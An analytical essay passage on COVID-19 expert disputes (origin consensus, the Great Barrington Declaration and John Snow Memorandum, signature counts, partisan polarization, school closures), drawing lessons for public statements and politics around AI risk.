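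In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed Fauci steering intelligence assessments towards a natural origin and lying about it to Congress. Her office's press release, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (ODNI, 2026), treats the leak as a fact. Fauci had told Congress in 2024 that accusations of a cover-up were "preposterous". In July 2026 he declined to answer dozens of questions from senators, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (Associated Press, 2026). A witness can do that without being guilty. If Gabbard were right about Fauci's conduct, that would be a reason to distrust some of the assessments, but it would not show how the first patient caught the virus.

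### The cost of a premature consensus

A premature consensus is public agreement among experts that is firmer than the evidence at the time justifies. The consensus of early 2020 was premature even if the virus came from the market, because it has to be judged by what scientists knew then. They knew enough to reject the claim that the virus was a weapon and to favour a natural origin, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident.

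Such a consensus can damage credibility even when it is right, because listeners who cannot check the evidence rely on how strongly experts word their claims. If experts say "implausible" equally often about things with a 1% chance and things with a 20% chance, listeners should take the word to mean about 10%, even when 1% is correct. The experts then have no stronger words for later conclusions that are nearly certain, such as that vaccines do not cause autism.

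It also makes agreement less informative. Twenty-seven signatures are weaker evidence than 27 independent judgments if one person wrote the text and chose whom to ask, and if scientists with doubts kept quiet. Someone who believes that Andersen misled the public in 2020 will also be inclined to discount the studies he worked on in 2022, however good they are. If he and his colleagues had written in 2020 that a natural origin was more likely and an accident possible, those studies would have looked like progress on an open question.

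Scientists who wanted to calm the debate had a serious reason: they needed Chinese colleagues to keep sharing data and feared that accusations would stop them. A more open attitude abroad probably would not have persuaded China to release the laboratories' records either. But the scientists could have condemned the claim that the virus was a weapon, and the abuse of Chinese scientists, without ruling out a laboratory accident.

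This is a reason to limit joint statements about AI to what their signatories agree on. The 2023 statement on extinction mostly did so, because it called the risk a global priority without saying how likely it was. People who thought the chance was 2% could sign it alongside people who thought it was 50%. Campaigners claim a consensus that the statement does not contain when they cite its signatures as proof that experts expect a catastrophe. So do critics who say that experts have dismissed the danger as science fiction.

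## The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

The Lancet statement on the virus's origin faced no organized opposition at the time. On lockdowns, by contrast, two groups of scientists published opposing advice ten days apart in October 2020, and both collected signatures.

### Two plans for the second wave

Harvard biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta, and Stanford physician and health economist Jay Bhattacharya wrote the Great Barrington Declaration between 2 and 4 October. According to PolitiFact, they wrote it after a meeting hosted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a libertarian think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts.

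In the *Great Barrington Declaration*, Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya (2020) blamed lockdowns for missed childhood vaccinations, fewer cancer screenings and worse mental health, and said the young and the working class bore the heaviest burden. They wrote that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young. They therefore argued for "Focused Protection", in which people at minimal risk should return to normal life at once and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society protected everyone else until it reached herd immunity. Nursing homes would use staff who were already immune, and retired people would have groceries delivered. For harder cases, such as grandparents who live with schoolchildren, they wrote only that public health professionals could work out the measures.

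Alwan, Burgess and colleagues (2020) replied with the John Snow Memorandum, named after the physician who traced a cholera outbreak in Victorian London to a water pump. They published it in The Lancet as a letter with 31 authors, titled *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*. They called herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy" and wanted restrictions to continue until infections were low enough for testing, tracing and isolation to control. They reported no sponsor and listed individual interests, such as one author's work with Pfizer. They also agreed that lockdowns had harmed health and the economy, a point that people contrasting the two texts often missed.

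### Where they disagreed

The dispute was about whether governments could shield the vulnerable, how long immunity would last, how soon vaccines would arrive, and how much harm restrictions caused.

Shielding had to work very well to keep deaths low. Suppose a country of 10 million has 2 million vulnerable people, who face a 3% risk of death if infected, and 8 million others, who face a risk of 0.03%. If 60% of the others catch the virus, about 1,400 of them die, but 6,000 of the vulnerable die even if only 10% of them catch it. The large difference in risk makes shielding attractive, but it also means that most deaths can occur among the few vulnerable people who are infected. Alwan and colleagues thought it inevitable that shielding would fail to protect many of the vulnerable, since they made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions.

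Later evidence mostly supports the critics of focused protection. Researchers at Swansea University found known infections in 5.9% of people in Wales whom the government had told to shield and 5.7% of the rest of the population. The comparison is imperfect because the people told to shield were sicker, went to hospital more and probably had more tests. Supporters of the declaration can also reply that a letter telling people to stay at home is a poor version of focused protection. But nobody has shown that a better version worked in a large country while the virus spread freely among everyone else.

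Both sides were partly right about immunity. Alwan and colleagues warned that there was no evidence of lasting protection after infection and predicted recurrent epidemics, which did occur. In a 2023 Lancet paper that pooled 65 studies, the COVID-19 Forecasting Team estimated that ten months after an infection, people had only about 36% protection against catching the first Omicron variant but still had about 89% protection against severe disease. Infection therefore made people much less likely to die if they caught the virus again, as the declaration implied, but it did not produce the stable herd immunity that was supposed to let vulnerable people stop isolating.

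The timing of vaccines mattered most, because postponing an infection saves few lives unless better protection or treatment arrives in the meantime. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya thought waiting for a vaccine would do irreparable damage. One of their co-signers, the geographer Mike Hulme, wrote (in *COVID-19*) that a vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous harm. Alwan and colleagues expected vaccines "within the coming months". Pfizer announced a successful trial on 9 November, five weeks after the declaration, and by mid-February Britain had offered a first dose to everyone over 70. In the example above, a vaccine that cuts the risk of death by 90% reduces deaths among the vulnerable from 6,000 to 600.

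This was not only luck, since several large trials were already under way in October, but no one could be sure the trials would succeed. *The COVID-19 pandemic*, an article from April 2021, points out that the declaration would have become more important if the world had faced two or three more years without a vaccine.

The declaration is strongest on the harms of lockdowns, particularly in its warning about keeping children out of school. The John Snow Memorandum argued that these harms were worst where governments had failed to use the time lockdowns gave them, and cited Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand as proof that control was possible. New Zealand did keep infections low until most adults had been vaccinated. Vietnam lost control in 2021, before it had vaccinated many people, and tens of thousands died.

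### The "take down"

Three days after the declaration, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Anthony Fauci about its "fringe" epidemiologists. He wanted "a quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. AIER, which obtained the email through a freedom-of-information request, reports that Fauci replied the same night with a Wired article that he thought did this. Humanize (2023), a site critical of both men, reports that in public Collins called the proposal fringe and dangerous, and Fauci called it "total nonsense".

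Bhattacharya described this as a propaganda attack by his own government. According to News-Press NOW, he later told Congress that the leading science agencies had targeted him for suppression and censorship. He and Kulldorff also joined a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the case because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue. It did not decide whether officials had censored anyone.

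Critics answer that the proposal could have killed a great many people and that it was hardly silenced. Science-Based Medicine mocked the claim of silencing in an article written as if nobody had heard of the declaration. Collins himself mentioned in an email that its authors had met the health secretary. Pimenta, a doctor who signed the memorandum, noted reports that the White House was embracing the same thinking.

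Asking for a published rebuttal is not censorship, and a health official who believes that a plan would cause mass deaths ought to argue against it. But Collins directed NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so a scientist who depended on its grants and half agreed with the declaration had a reason to keep quiet. He also specified that the rebuttal should be devastating before anyone had written it. The word "fringe" implied that few experts held the view, but nobody had measured how many did.

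### From dissenter to director

A signatory of each document later ran a federal health agency. Rochelle Walensky, who signed the memorandum, became director of the CDC in January 2021. The Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH on 25 March 2025 by 53 votes to 47, along party lines, according to Roll Call's *Senate confirms Bhattacharya to lead NIH* (2025). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported that he had promised more open debate and greater public trust in science.

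In June, NIH staff took Bhattacharya up on this by publishing a protest against cuts and political interference. They called it the Bethesda Declaration, after the town where NIH has its headquarters, and told him they had modelled it on his Great Barrington Declaration. "He is proud of his statement, and we are proud of ours," one of them said, according to Fortune (2025). Bhattacharya replied that the staff's declaration contained "fundamental misconceptions" about NIH policy, according to Scientific American's *Planned NIH Cuts Threaten Americans’ Health, Senators Charge in Tense Hearing*. He met some of the signers in July.

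A year later, Adams, Anjos Breeden and colleagues wrote in *The Bethesda Declaration* that Bhattacharya had largely ignored them. They counted 5,522 terminated grants and described a culture of fear in which staff no longer gave honest scientific advice. Howard (2026), in *An Eponym for Scientific Censorship in America*, accuses Bhattacharya of the censorship he used to complain about. These accounts come from his opponents, and his record is mixed. In September 2026 he refused an order from President Trump to cut Harvard's research grants, according to a Politico report cited in The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Director Bhattacharya Refuses Trump Demand to Cut Harvard Funding, Politico Reports* (2026).

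He has also continued his quarrel with Fauci. In July 2026, while running both CDC and NIH, he said that Fauci had "abused the place of power", according to CBS News' *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"* (2026). In November, besides challenging the *Nature Medicine* paper, he chose the permanent director of NIAID, Fauci's former institute, as Newsroom America's *NIH Names Dr. John H. Powers III Permanent Director of NIAID* (2026) reports. As a result, many people now judge the declaration by what they think of the administration he serves, although none of this bears on whether focused protection would have worked.

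### Who signed

The three authors first emailed a few colleagues, most of whom agreed to co-sign, according to Catholic Business Journal's *Focused Protection from COVID-19*. They then opened the declaration to everyone. The BMJ reported almost 6,300 signatures from medical practitioners and public health scientists within two days of publication. But signers chose their own category on a web form ("Concerned Citizen", scientist or practitioner), and a British broadcaster found a "Dr. Johnny Bananas" among them. The organizers later made the list private.

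According to its website, the declaration had been signed by 811,461 concerned citizens, 44,541 medical practitioners and 15,019 medical and public health scientists by November 2021. Citizens made up 93% of the total and scientists less than 2%. Yet FOX 13's *Senate confirms Jay Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health* credited the declaration to more than 900,000 "public health and disease experts", about 60 times the number of self-described scientists. The memorandum's website listed 4,200 names in November 2021.

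These counts come from *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* (2022) by John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who signed neither text. He wanted to know whether the declaration really was a minority view among experts, so he looked up how often other scientists cited the original signatories and how many Twitter followers those signatories had in April 2021.

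| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most cited in their field | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account | 19 | 34 |
| Median number of followers | 0 | 31,600 |
| More than 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |

Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was clearly not a fringe view compared with the memorandum, and that the memorandum's Twitter following may have made it look dominant. The first conclusion answers Collins's insult fairly well, but only on the signers' standing. The second is a guess, since Ioannidis did not measure whether Twitter affected people's impressions.

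The study does not answer its own question, as Statistical Modeling's *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians, and the difficulty of introducing satire* (2022) argues. Ioannidis measured how eminent the signers were, which cannot show what share of experts agreed with them. The declaration's most-cited signers also worked in varied fields, and included a philosopher, a biophysicist and Hulme, whose main field in the database was meteorology. Ioannidis himself noted that the vast majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither text. His database covered about eight million authors. The top 2% would be roughly 160,000 people, and the two original lists together contained 36 of them.

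Orac (2022), a medical blogger, attacked another part of Ioannidis's paper, the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with the following that their citations would predict. Its inventor meant it as satire. Ioannidis's published figures also don't follow from the formula he gives. Trisha Greenhalgh, a signer of the memorandum, had 121,700 followers and 28,003 citations, so her index should be 121,700 ÷ (43.3 × 28,003^0.32), or about 106, but he reports 689. His figures match the formula only if one replaces total citations with the H-index, a much smaller number (81 for Greenhalgh). The correct values would still be far above 5, the level at which the inventor thought a scientist's fame exceeded what their work justified, so Ioannidis's point still holds, although the error exaggerates it.

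Two days before Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya signed the Great Barrington Declaration, Ioannidis argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020) that the number of signatories should not settle scientific truth.

### How two lists make a field look split

A signed statement can show that some qualified people hold a view. For example, 47 signatories with university posts are enough to disprove the claim that no serious scientist doubts lockdowns. But a signed statement can't show what share of the field agrees, because nobody knows how many people saw the text and declined to sign.

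Suppose a field has 10,000 experts, of whom 9,000 favour restrictions and 1,000 oppose them. The opponents feel ignored, so 45% of them sign a protest. The majority see less need to sign anything, and only 5% of them sign the reply. Each list then has 450 names. A journalist who reports both lists will make a field that divides nine to one look evenly split. An evenly split field could produce the same lists, so readers can't tell from the lists alone how the field divides.

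The same objection can be made to the John Snow Memorandum, which Alwan and colleagues presented as their view of the "evidence-based consensus". Most experts may have agreed with them, but 31 authors and a few thousand signatures could not establish that.

A signature also doesn't show why someone signed. Someone might have signed the declaration because they thought shielding would work, because they expected no vaccine for years, or because they could not bear to see schools closed. Vaccine trial results in November 2020 refuted only the second reason. *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* describes a method that separates such reasons. A panel of 386 experts from 112 countries and territories voted on separate statements and recommendations, and the researchers published the level of agreement on each. The organizers chose the panel, so it was not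 a random sample.

### Signed statements about AI

Signatures are good at showing who shares a concern. The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk of May 2023 made it harder to dismiss the fear as one held only by a few outsiders, because some of the most cited researchers in the field and the heads of the leading companies signed it.

The replies soon turned into a dispute about how many experts held each view. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the most common reaction among AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming". Like Collins's "fringe", this claim about expert opinion had no count to support it. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures that presented AI as a force for good rather than a threat to humanity. Someone who thinks AI will probably do great good but has a 5%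 chance of ending in disaster could have signed both texts, though a reader could easily have taken them as evidence of a divided profession.

A survey is a better guide to how opinion is divided. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI was 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and AI has changed a lot since. Still, the results fit neither the claim that experts expect a catastrophe nor the claim that they dismiss the idea.

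In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a more demanding statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Anyone could sign, and more than 100,000 people did. The range of signatories is good evidence that the concern crosses party lines, but it is very little evidence of what experts think. A campaigner who described the signatories as "100,000 experts" would be repeating FOX 13's mistake.

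Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, reasonably objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. Signers of the extinction statement had to agree only that a risk deserved priority, but the case for a prohibition also depends on whether governments could enforce it, what people would lose by waiting, and whether safety research could make progress in the meantime. People who agree about the danger can differ on all of these, much as the two groups in 2020 agreed that the virus was deadly to the old but disagreed about what to do. The signatures also can't establish whether the statement's own condition, a broad scientific consensus, has been met. That would require asking a representative sample of researchers about each question separately and publishing how many disagreed.

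## How precautions became party positions

American voters had divided over the virus by the time scientists published their rival plans in October 2020. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. Support for travel restrictions was similarly high in both parties. By the autumn only about half of Republicans still supported them, and Democratic support was higher.

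Politicization happens when a factual or practical question becomes a mark of party loyalty. It usually starts when party leaders talk about the subject differently. News reports then present the subject through those leaders, and supporters learn what their own side expects of them. For COVID-19, the evidence on leaders and social pressure is fairly good, but the evidence on news coverage is mixed.

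### Leaders and followers

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that followers use to form a view. People who have no time to read about respiratory viruses can reasonably rely on such cues, but the politician may have taken a position for reasons unrelated to the virus.

*Elusive consensus* (Green, Edgerton and colleagues, 2020) studied tweets that members of Congress sent between January and March 2020. A computer model often correctly predicted the author's party from a tweet's text and date. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and stressed the threat to public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and businesses. Members could therefore send a partisan signal without denying that the virus was dangerous.

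When President Trump announced the CDC's new mask advice on 3 April 2020, he called it voluntary and said, "I am choosing not to do it." In *Estimating the COVID-Related Deaths Attributable to President Trump's Early Pronouncements About Masks*, Hahn (2020) attributed between 4,244 and 12,202 deaths by that September to such remarks. But Hahn assumed that Trump had caused between 25% and 75% of Americans' failure to wear masks, so the calculation can't show whether the remarks had any effect.

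Partisan differences in behaviour appeared early. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* describes a survey from late March 2020 in which Democrats were already more worried than Republicans and more likely to report keeping their distance. *A tale of two pandemics* compared phone-location data from counties with different voting records. A gap in how often people left home arose quickly once the pandemic began, and it lasted. The gap was mostly in trips unrelated to work, so differences in who could work from home do not explain it well.

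*Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* gives averages from surveys over the first 13 months or so:

| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily contacts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Wore a mask, among those with contacts | 54.8% | 53.8% | 65.6% |
| Vaccinated by May 2021 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 74.0% |

Despite the conflict over masks, more than half of each group wore them and got vaccinated. Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility*, found that Republican partisanship was associated with more movement when restrictions tightened but less when deaths rose. This pattern looks more like resistance to orders than disbelief in the virus, though data on places can't show what individuals were thinking.

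Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that political ideology predicted critical care doctors' beliefs about treatments, despite their expertise, just as it predicted laypeople's. The doctors' differences correlated with their preferences in partisan cable news, not with how much research they had seen.

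### News coverage and social pressure

The University of Michigan's *Early COVID-19 news coverage amplified political divide* summarizes a study of American news from the first months of the pandemic. Newspapers and network television both used highly polarized language, and newspapers mentioned politicians more often relative to scientists than television did. The researchers thought such coverage was likely to widen party differences, but they did not test its effect on audiences.

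*Politicizing the pandemic* reached a milder conclusion from front-page articles published between February and May 2020. Only about one in ten presented the pandemic as a contest between parties, and local papers did this much less often than The New York Times and The Washington Post. Both studies can be right, because an article can quote a governor without being about party conflict. But if readers learn a party's position just from seeing who is speaking, articles like that may matter too.

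The evidence is better on what happens once people know the other side's position. *Descriptive norms can “backfire” in hyper-polarized contexts* (Rand and Yoeli, 2024) reports three experiments from 2022. The researchers told some Biden supporters that nine out of ten Trump supporters they had asked would never wear masks indoors. These participants then planned to wear masks slightly more often than participants who had read nothing about others (d between 0.16 and 0.22). One of the three experiments also tested the same statistic about "Americans" and about Biden supporters, and neither version had a clear effect.

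Rand and Yoeli also asked participants how other Biden supporters, and their own friends and family, would feel if the participant went without a mask. About 41% of those who had read about Trump supporters expected at least slight disapproval, compared with 31% of the rest. But reading about Trump supporters barely changed whether participants thought a mask made someone look like a Biden supporter. This suggests that fear of disapproval from one's own side mattered more than a wish to show party membership, even though people often describe masks as a party badge.

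Based on this, Rand and Yoeli suggest that publicizing the other side's bad behaviour can help in a polarized setting. That advice is risky because they had left out Trump supporters, almost none of whom intended to wear a mask in a pilot, and so could not learn how such publicity would affect the people it describes. The statistic was also strategic messaging, since the researchers had picked the ten people to produce it. They told participants afterwards that the full results were different.

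### The same policy from a different politician

The strongest evidence on elite cues comes from experiments that keep a policy the same and change who proposes it. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues) reports one such experiment, run in August 2020 with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Participants read one of two plans for distancing and lockdowns, attributed to left-leaning politicians, right-leaning politicians, a coalition of both, or experts.

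On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated a plan 1.00 on average if their own side had proposed it and 0.66 if the other side had. Plans from experts scored 0.99, and plans from the coalition 0.93. The gap between own-side and other-side ratings was larger than average in Sweden and Italy and not unusually large in the United States, and there was no sign of it in Britain.

The gap grew from a third of a point, which is small on a seven-point scale, to about four times that when Flores and colleagues asked 2,463 of the Americans about sharing vaccines with other countries, around the presidential election that November. Democrats rated a plan 1.13 if Joe Biden and his party had proposed it and −0.15 if Trump and his party had. Republicans rated a Republican plan 1.36 and a Democratic one −0.05. Either the election or the new subject could explain the increase.

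The study's title says experts depolarize opinion, which slightly overstates the result. Experts did about as well with listeners as the listeners' own party did, and they avoided the penalty for belonging to the opposing party. They can do this only while both parties see them as neutral.

Baxter-King and colleagues ran ten experiments on 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022, and their results on Fauci suggest that this neutrality may not last. In October 2020, telling people he had endorsed a future vaccine raised the share who intended to take it by 5.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between the parties. An endorsement from Trump lowered it by 9.2 points on average, because it put off Democrats more than it encouraged strong Republicans. By April 2021, Fauci's endorsement no longer raised intentions, but the researchers were by then asking only unvaccinated people, a more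 reluctant group, so they could not tell whether his reputation had changed. In that group, endorsements from Biden and Barack Obama each lowered intentions by about ten points, even among Democrats.

Telling people what the CDC recommended shifted opinion in both parties by similar amounts. In June 2021, this information raised support for letting only vaccinated people go without masks from about 24% to 30%. In September, it raised support for masks for everyone by only 1.5 points. Facts about boosters and an expected winter surge raised intentions to get a booster by more than eight points, though some other facts had little effect on anyone.

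Politicians can still persuade their own voters. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed short videos to 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get it. The sample was small, but the result fits the reaction of strong Republicans in October 2020. A health agency would want this endorsement to reach Trump's voters but not Democrats, and it is hard to limit a president's audience in that way.

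### Did the split cost lives?

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to 2017 voter records (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023). It estimated how many people in each party would have died without a pandemic and counted the deaths above that number.

The study found no clear difference in excess deaths between Republicans and Democrats through March 2021. From April to December, when every adult could get a vaccine, there were about 26 extra deaths for every 100 expected among Republicans and 18 among Democrats. After adjusting for age and state, the gap was 7.7 percentage points. It was larger in counties where fewer people had taken the vaccine.

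The timing of the partisan gap in deaths suggests that vaccines explain it. Masks and distancing could have helped without producing an earlier gap, because one person's mask also protects neighbours who vote differently, while a vaccine's protection against death goes mostly to the person who takes it.

But Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or the causes of death, and their records missed about a sixth of American deaths. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and in Florida it was not statistically significant over the whole pandemic. Republicans may also have differed from Democrats in health, income or insurance, although to explain the gap, those differences would have had to start mattering much more in 2021. An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated the gap after vaccines became available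 at 10.4 points, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

### Countries where parties stayed together

Canada shows that the split was avoidable, at least at first. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) read 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of parliament from the three main national parties. None of the tweets called the danger exaggerated, and all three parties urged distancing about equally. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April 2020, supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how much they practised distancing or how serious they thought the virus was, after the researchers adjusted for ideology and background.

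Canadians' views of the virus did differ by ideology. Those with consistently left-wing views rated its seriousness at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for those with consistently right-wing views. A Conservative leader who wanted to campaign against restrictions would have found an audience. None of the parties did so in those weeks, but Merkley and colleagues published in April 2020, too early to know how long the parties' agreement would last. By early 2022, some Conservative politicians were supporting truck drivers who had blockaded Ottawa over vaccine rules.

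Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed the virus. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks in excess deaths where more people had voted for him. This fits the idea that leaders matter, but figures for whole towns cannot show whether his voters were the ones who died. Few studies compare countries. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found only nine eligible studies, all from the United States or Europe.

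### When scientists take sides

Along with politicians, some health workers and a scientific journal sent political signals. In June 2020 more than 1,200 American health workers signed a letter supporting protests against racism, while distinguishing them from protests against lockdowns. That October the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, citing Trump's handling of the pandemic.

*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how the endorsement affected trust among 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read the summary rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was than those who did not, a very large effect for one short message. Their trust in American scientists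 in general fell by about 0.15 standard deviations.

The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement hardly affected Biden supporters' choices and did not detectably change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

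In real life, most Trump supporters probably never heard about the endorsement, and Zhang did not test whether the effect lasted. The summary also harshly criticized Trump, which might have annoyed his supporters even without an endorsement. Scientists' endorsements cannot have started the split, because party differences in behaviour had appeared months earlier.

*Nature* replied in an editorial that inaction also does harm. If scientists say nothing while a president misleads people about a disease, some readers will take their silence as agreement. This is a good reason to correct the president but a weaker reason to tell people how to vote, especially if doing so changes no votes. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. Scientists may therefore risk less credibility by criticizing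 a policy than by supporting a candidate.

### AI and the American parties

Americans have not divided by party over AI as they did over masks. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. In focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026, both conservatives and liberals backed a "kill switch", which suggests that this agreement extends to emergency measures.

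Congress has also divided over AI in unusual ways. House Republicans had passed a budget bill that included a ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced systems for government evaluation before release.

The signals from presidents have been more partisan. In 2023 Biden ordered companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In October 2025 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. Two months later Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Some Republicans disagreed, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who wanted states to keep the power to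 regulate AI.

Local votes on data centers, which house the computers AI runs on, have not followed party lines either. In August 2025 the council of Tucson, a Democratic city in Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project. The same month St. Charles, in a Missouri county that had voted for Trump, banned new data centers for a year. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, found that 55% of the local politicians who had publicly opposed projects were Republicans. But residents mostly complained about electricity, water and noise, so these votes are weak evidence of whether people fear a catastrophe.

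On this evidence, concern about catastrophic AI risk still cuts across the parties. This may be partly because few voters treat AI as a priority, so most have had no reason to learn their party's position. Masks weren't a partisan issue in February 2020 either, but opinion divided along party lines within months of people having to decide whether to wear one. Researchers could test how fragile the agreement on AI is by repeating Flores and colleagues' experiment with one AI safety bill, telling some voters that it has a Republican sponsor, others that it has a Democratic sponsor, and the rest that it has one from each party.

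## The backlash against school closures and other restrictions

Party loyalty explains part of the anger over COVID-19 restrictions, but some of the restrictions did real harm. School closures are the clearest case. Governments had a reasonable argument for them in March 2020, but it was much weaker by that autumn, and pupils in many countries still stayed home for months longer.

### What officials knew in March 2020

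By February 2020 doctors suspected that children seldom became seriously ill with COVID-19, but they did not know whether children spread it. China had reported few infected children, either because children rarely caught the virus or because their infections went unnoticed. Closing schools would achieve little in the first case but might help a lot in the second. Whitty (2025), in *Ninth Witness Statement of Professor Sir Christopher Whitty*, quotes the note of a call on 11 February in which British officials said they "can't quite call that yet".

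SAGE's planners calculated that if children spread the virus as they spread flu, closing schools for more than eight weeks might lower the peak of the epidemic by 10% to 30%. Behavioural scientists warned that closures would hurt poorer families most, because they relied on free school meals and could not easily rearrange work. Modellers worried that grandparents would end up looking after the children. Whitty wanted to close schools last, and in an email on 15 March he put closure at the "emergency brake end" of the options. The restrictions the government announced the next day left schools open.

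On 18 March SAGE recommended closing schools. Its modellers thought the new restrictions would bring the reproduction number to about one, but could not say whether it would be above or below. They estimated that closing schools would lower it by another 10% to 20%. When the number is close to one, a cut of that size can decide whether cases grow or shrink. For example, if each case infects 1.1 others, 100 new cases grow to about 259 after ten rounds of infection, but if a 15% cut lowers the number to 0.935, they shrink to about 51. This was a serious argument because London's intensive care units were on course to fill by early April, although the modellers did not know how likely school closures were to make the difference.

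Schools closed to all but vulnerable children and the children of key workers. The Independent reports that advisers told Scottish ministers on 17 March that closures would not slow the virus "to a great extent". The ministers announced closures two days later.

The UK inquiry criticized how governments decided to close schools. According to Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, the inquiry contrasted the long deliberation over a London lockdown with the hasty decision on schools, and found that none of the four governments had first assessed the impact in detail. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) quotes its finding that governments closed schools "to protect the adult population". Since the closures harmed children and mostly benefited other people, governments had even more reason to find out how great the harm would be.

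### What they knew by the autumn

On 9 July 2020, SAGE agreed that the virus posed a low risk to children's health and that school closures did children significant harm. Outbreaks in schools seemed mostly to be extensions of outbreaks outside them, and SAGE saw a strong case for opening schools before other places.

The following month the UK Chief Medical Officers tried to reassure parents. They estimated that the virus killed 14 in every million infected children aged 5 to 14, a lower rate than for most seasonal flu infections. They contrasted this risk with "a certainty of long-term harm" to many children from missing school. Teachers were no more likely to die of COVID-19 than other people of working age.

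In May, Independent SAGE, a self-appointed group of scientists with no connection to the government's SAGE, had put out information implying that schools should stay shut. Whitty recalls that it circulated widely among school staff. Open schools still added somewhat to the spread of the virus, and in January 2021, with a more contagious variant spreading, British governments closed them again. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett blames the closures on the governments' failure to act sooner, when milder measures might have been enough. The evidence from the summer supported Whitty's original view that schools should be among the last places to close, though it did not rule out closing them again.

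### How long schools stayed closed, and what pupils lost

Economics Observatory gives UNESCO's counts of weeks of full or partial closure up to about June 2021:

| Country | Weeks |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 27 |
| World average | 39 |
| United States | 56 |
| Uganda | 59 |
| Nepal | 61 |

These counts include weeks when schools were closed only in some places or for some year groups, so many American pupils missed far fewer than 56 weeks. Uganda did not reopen its schools until January 2022, after more than 83 weeks, according to PBS's *World's longest education lockdown ends as Uganda's schools reopen* (2022).

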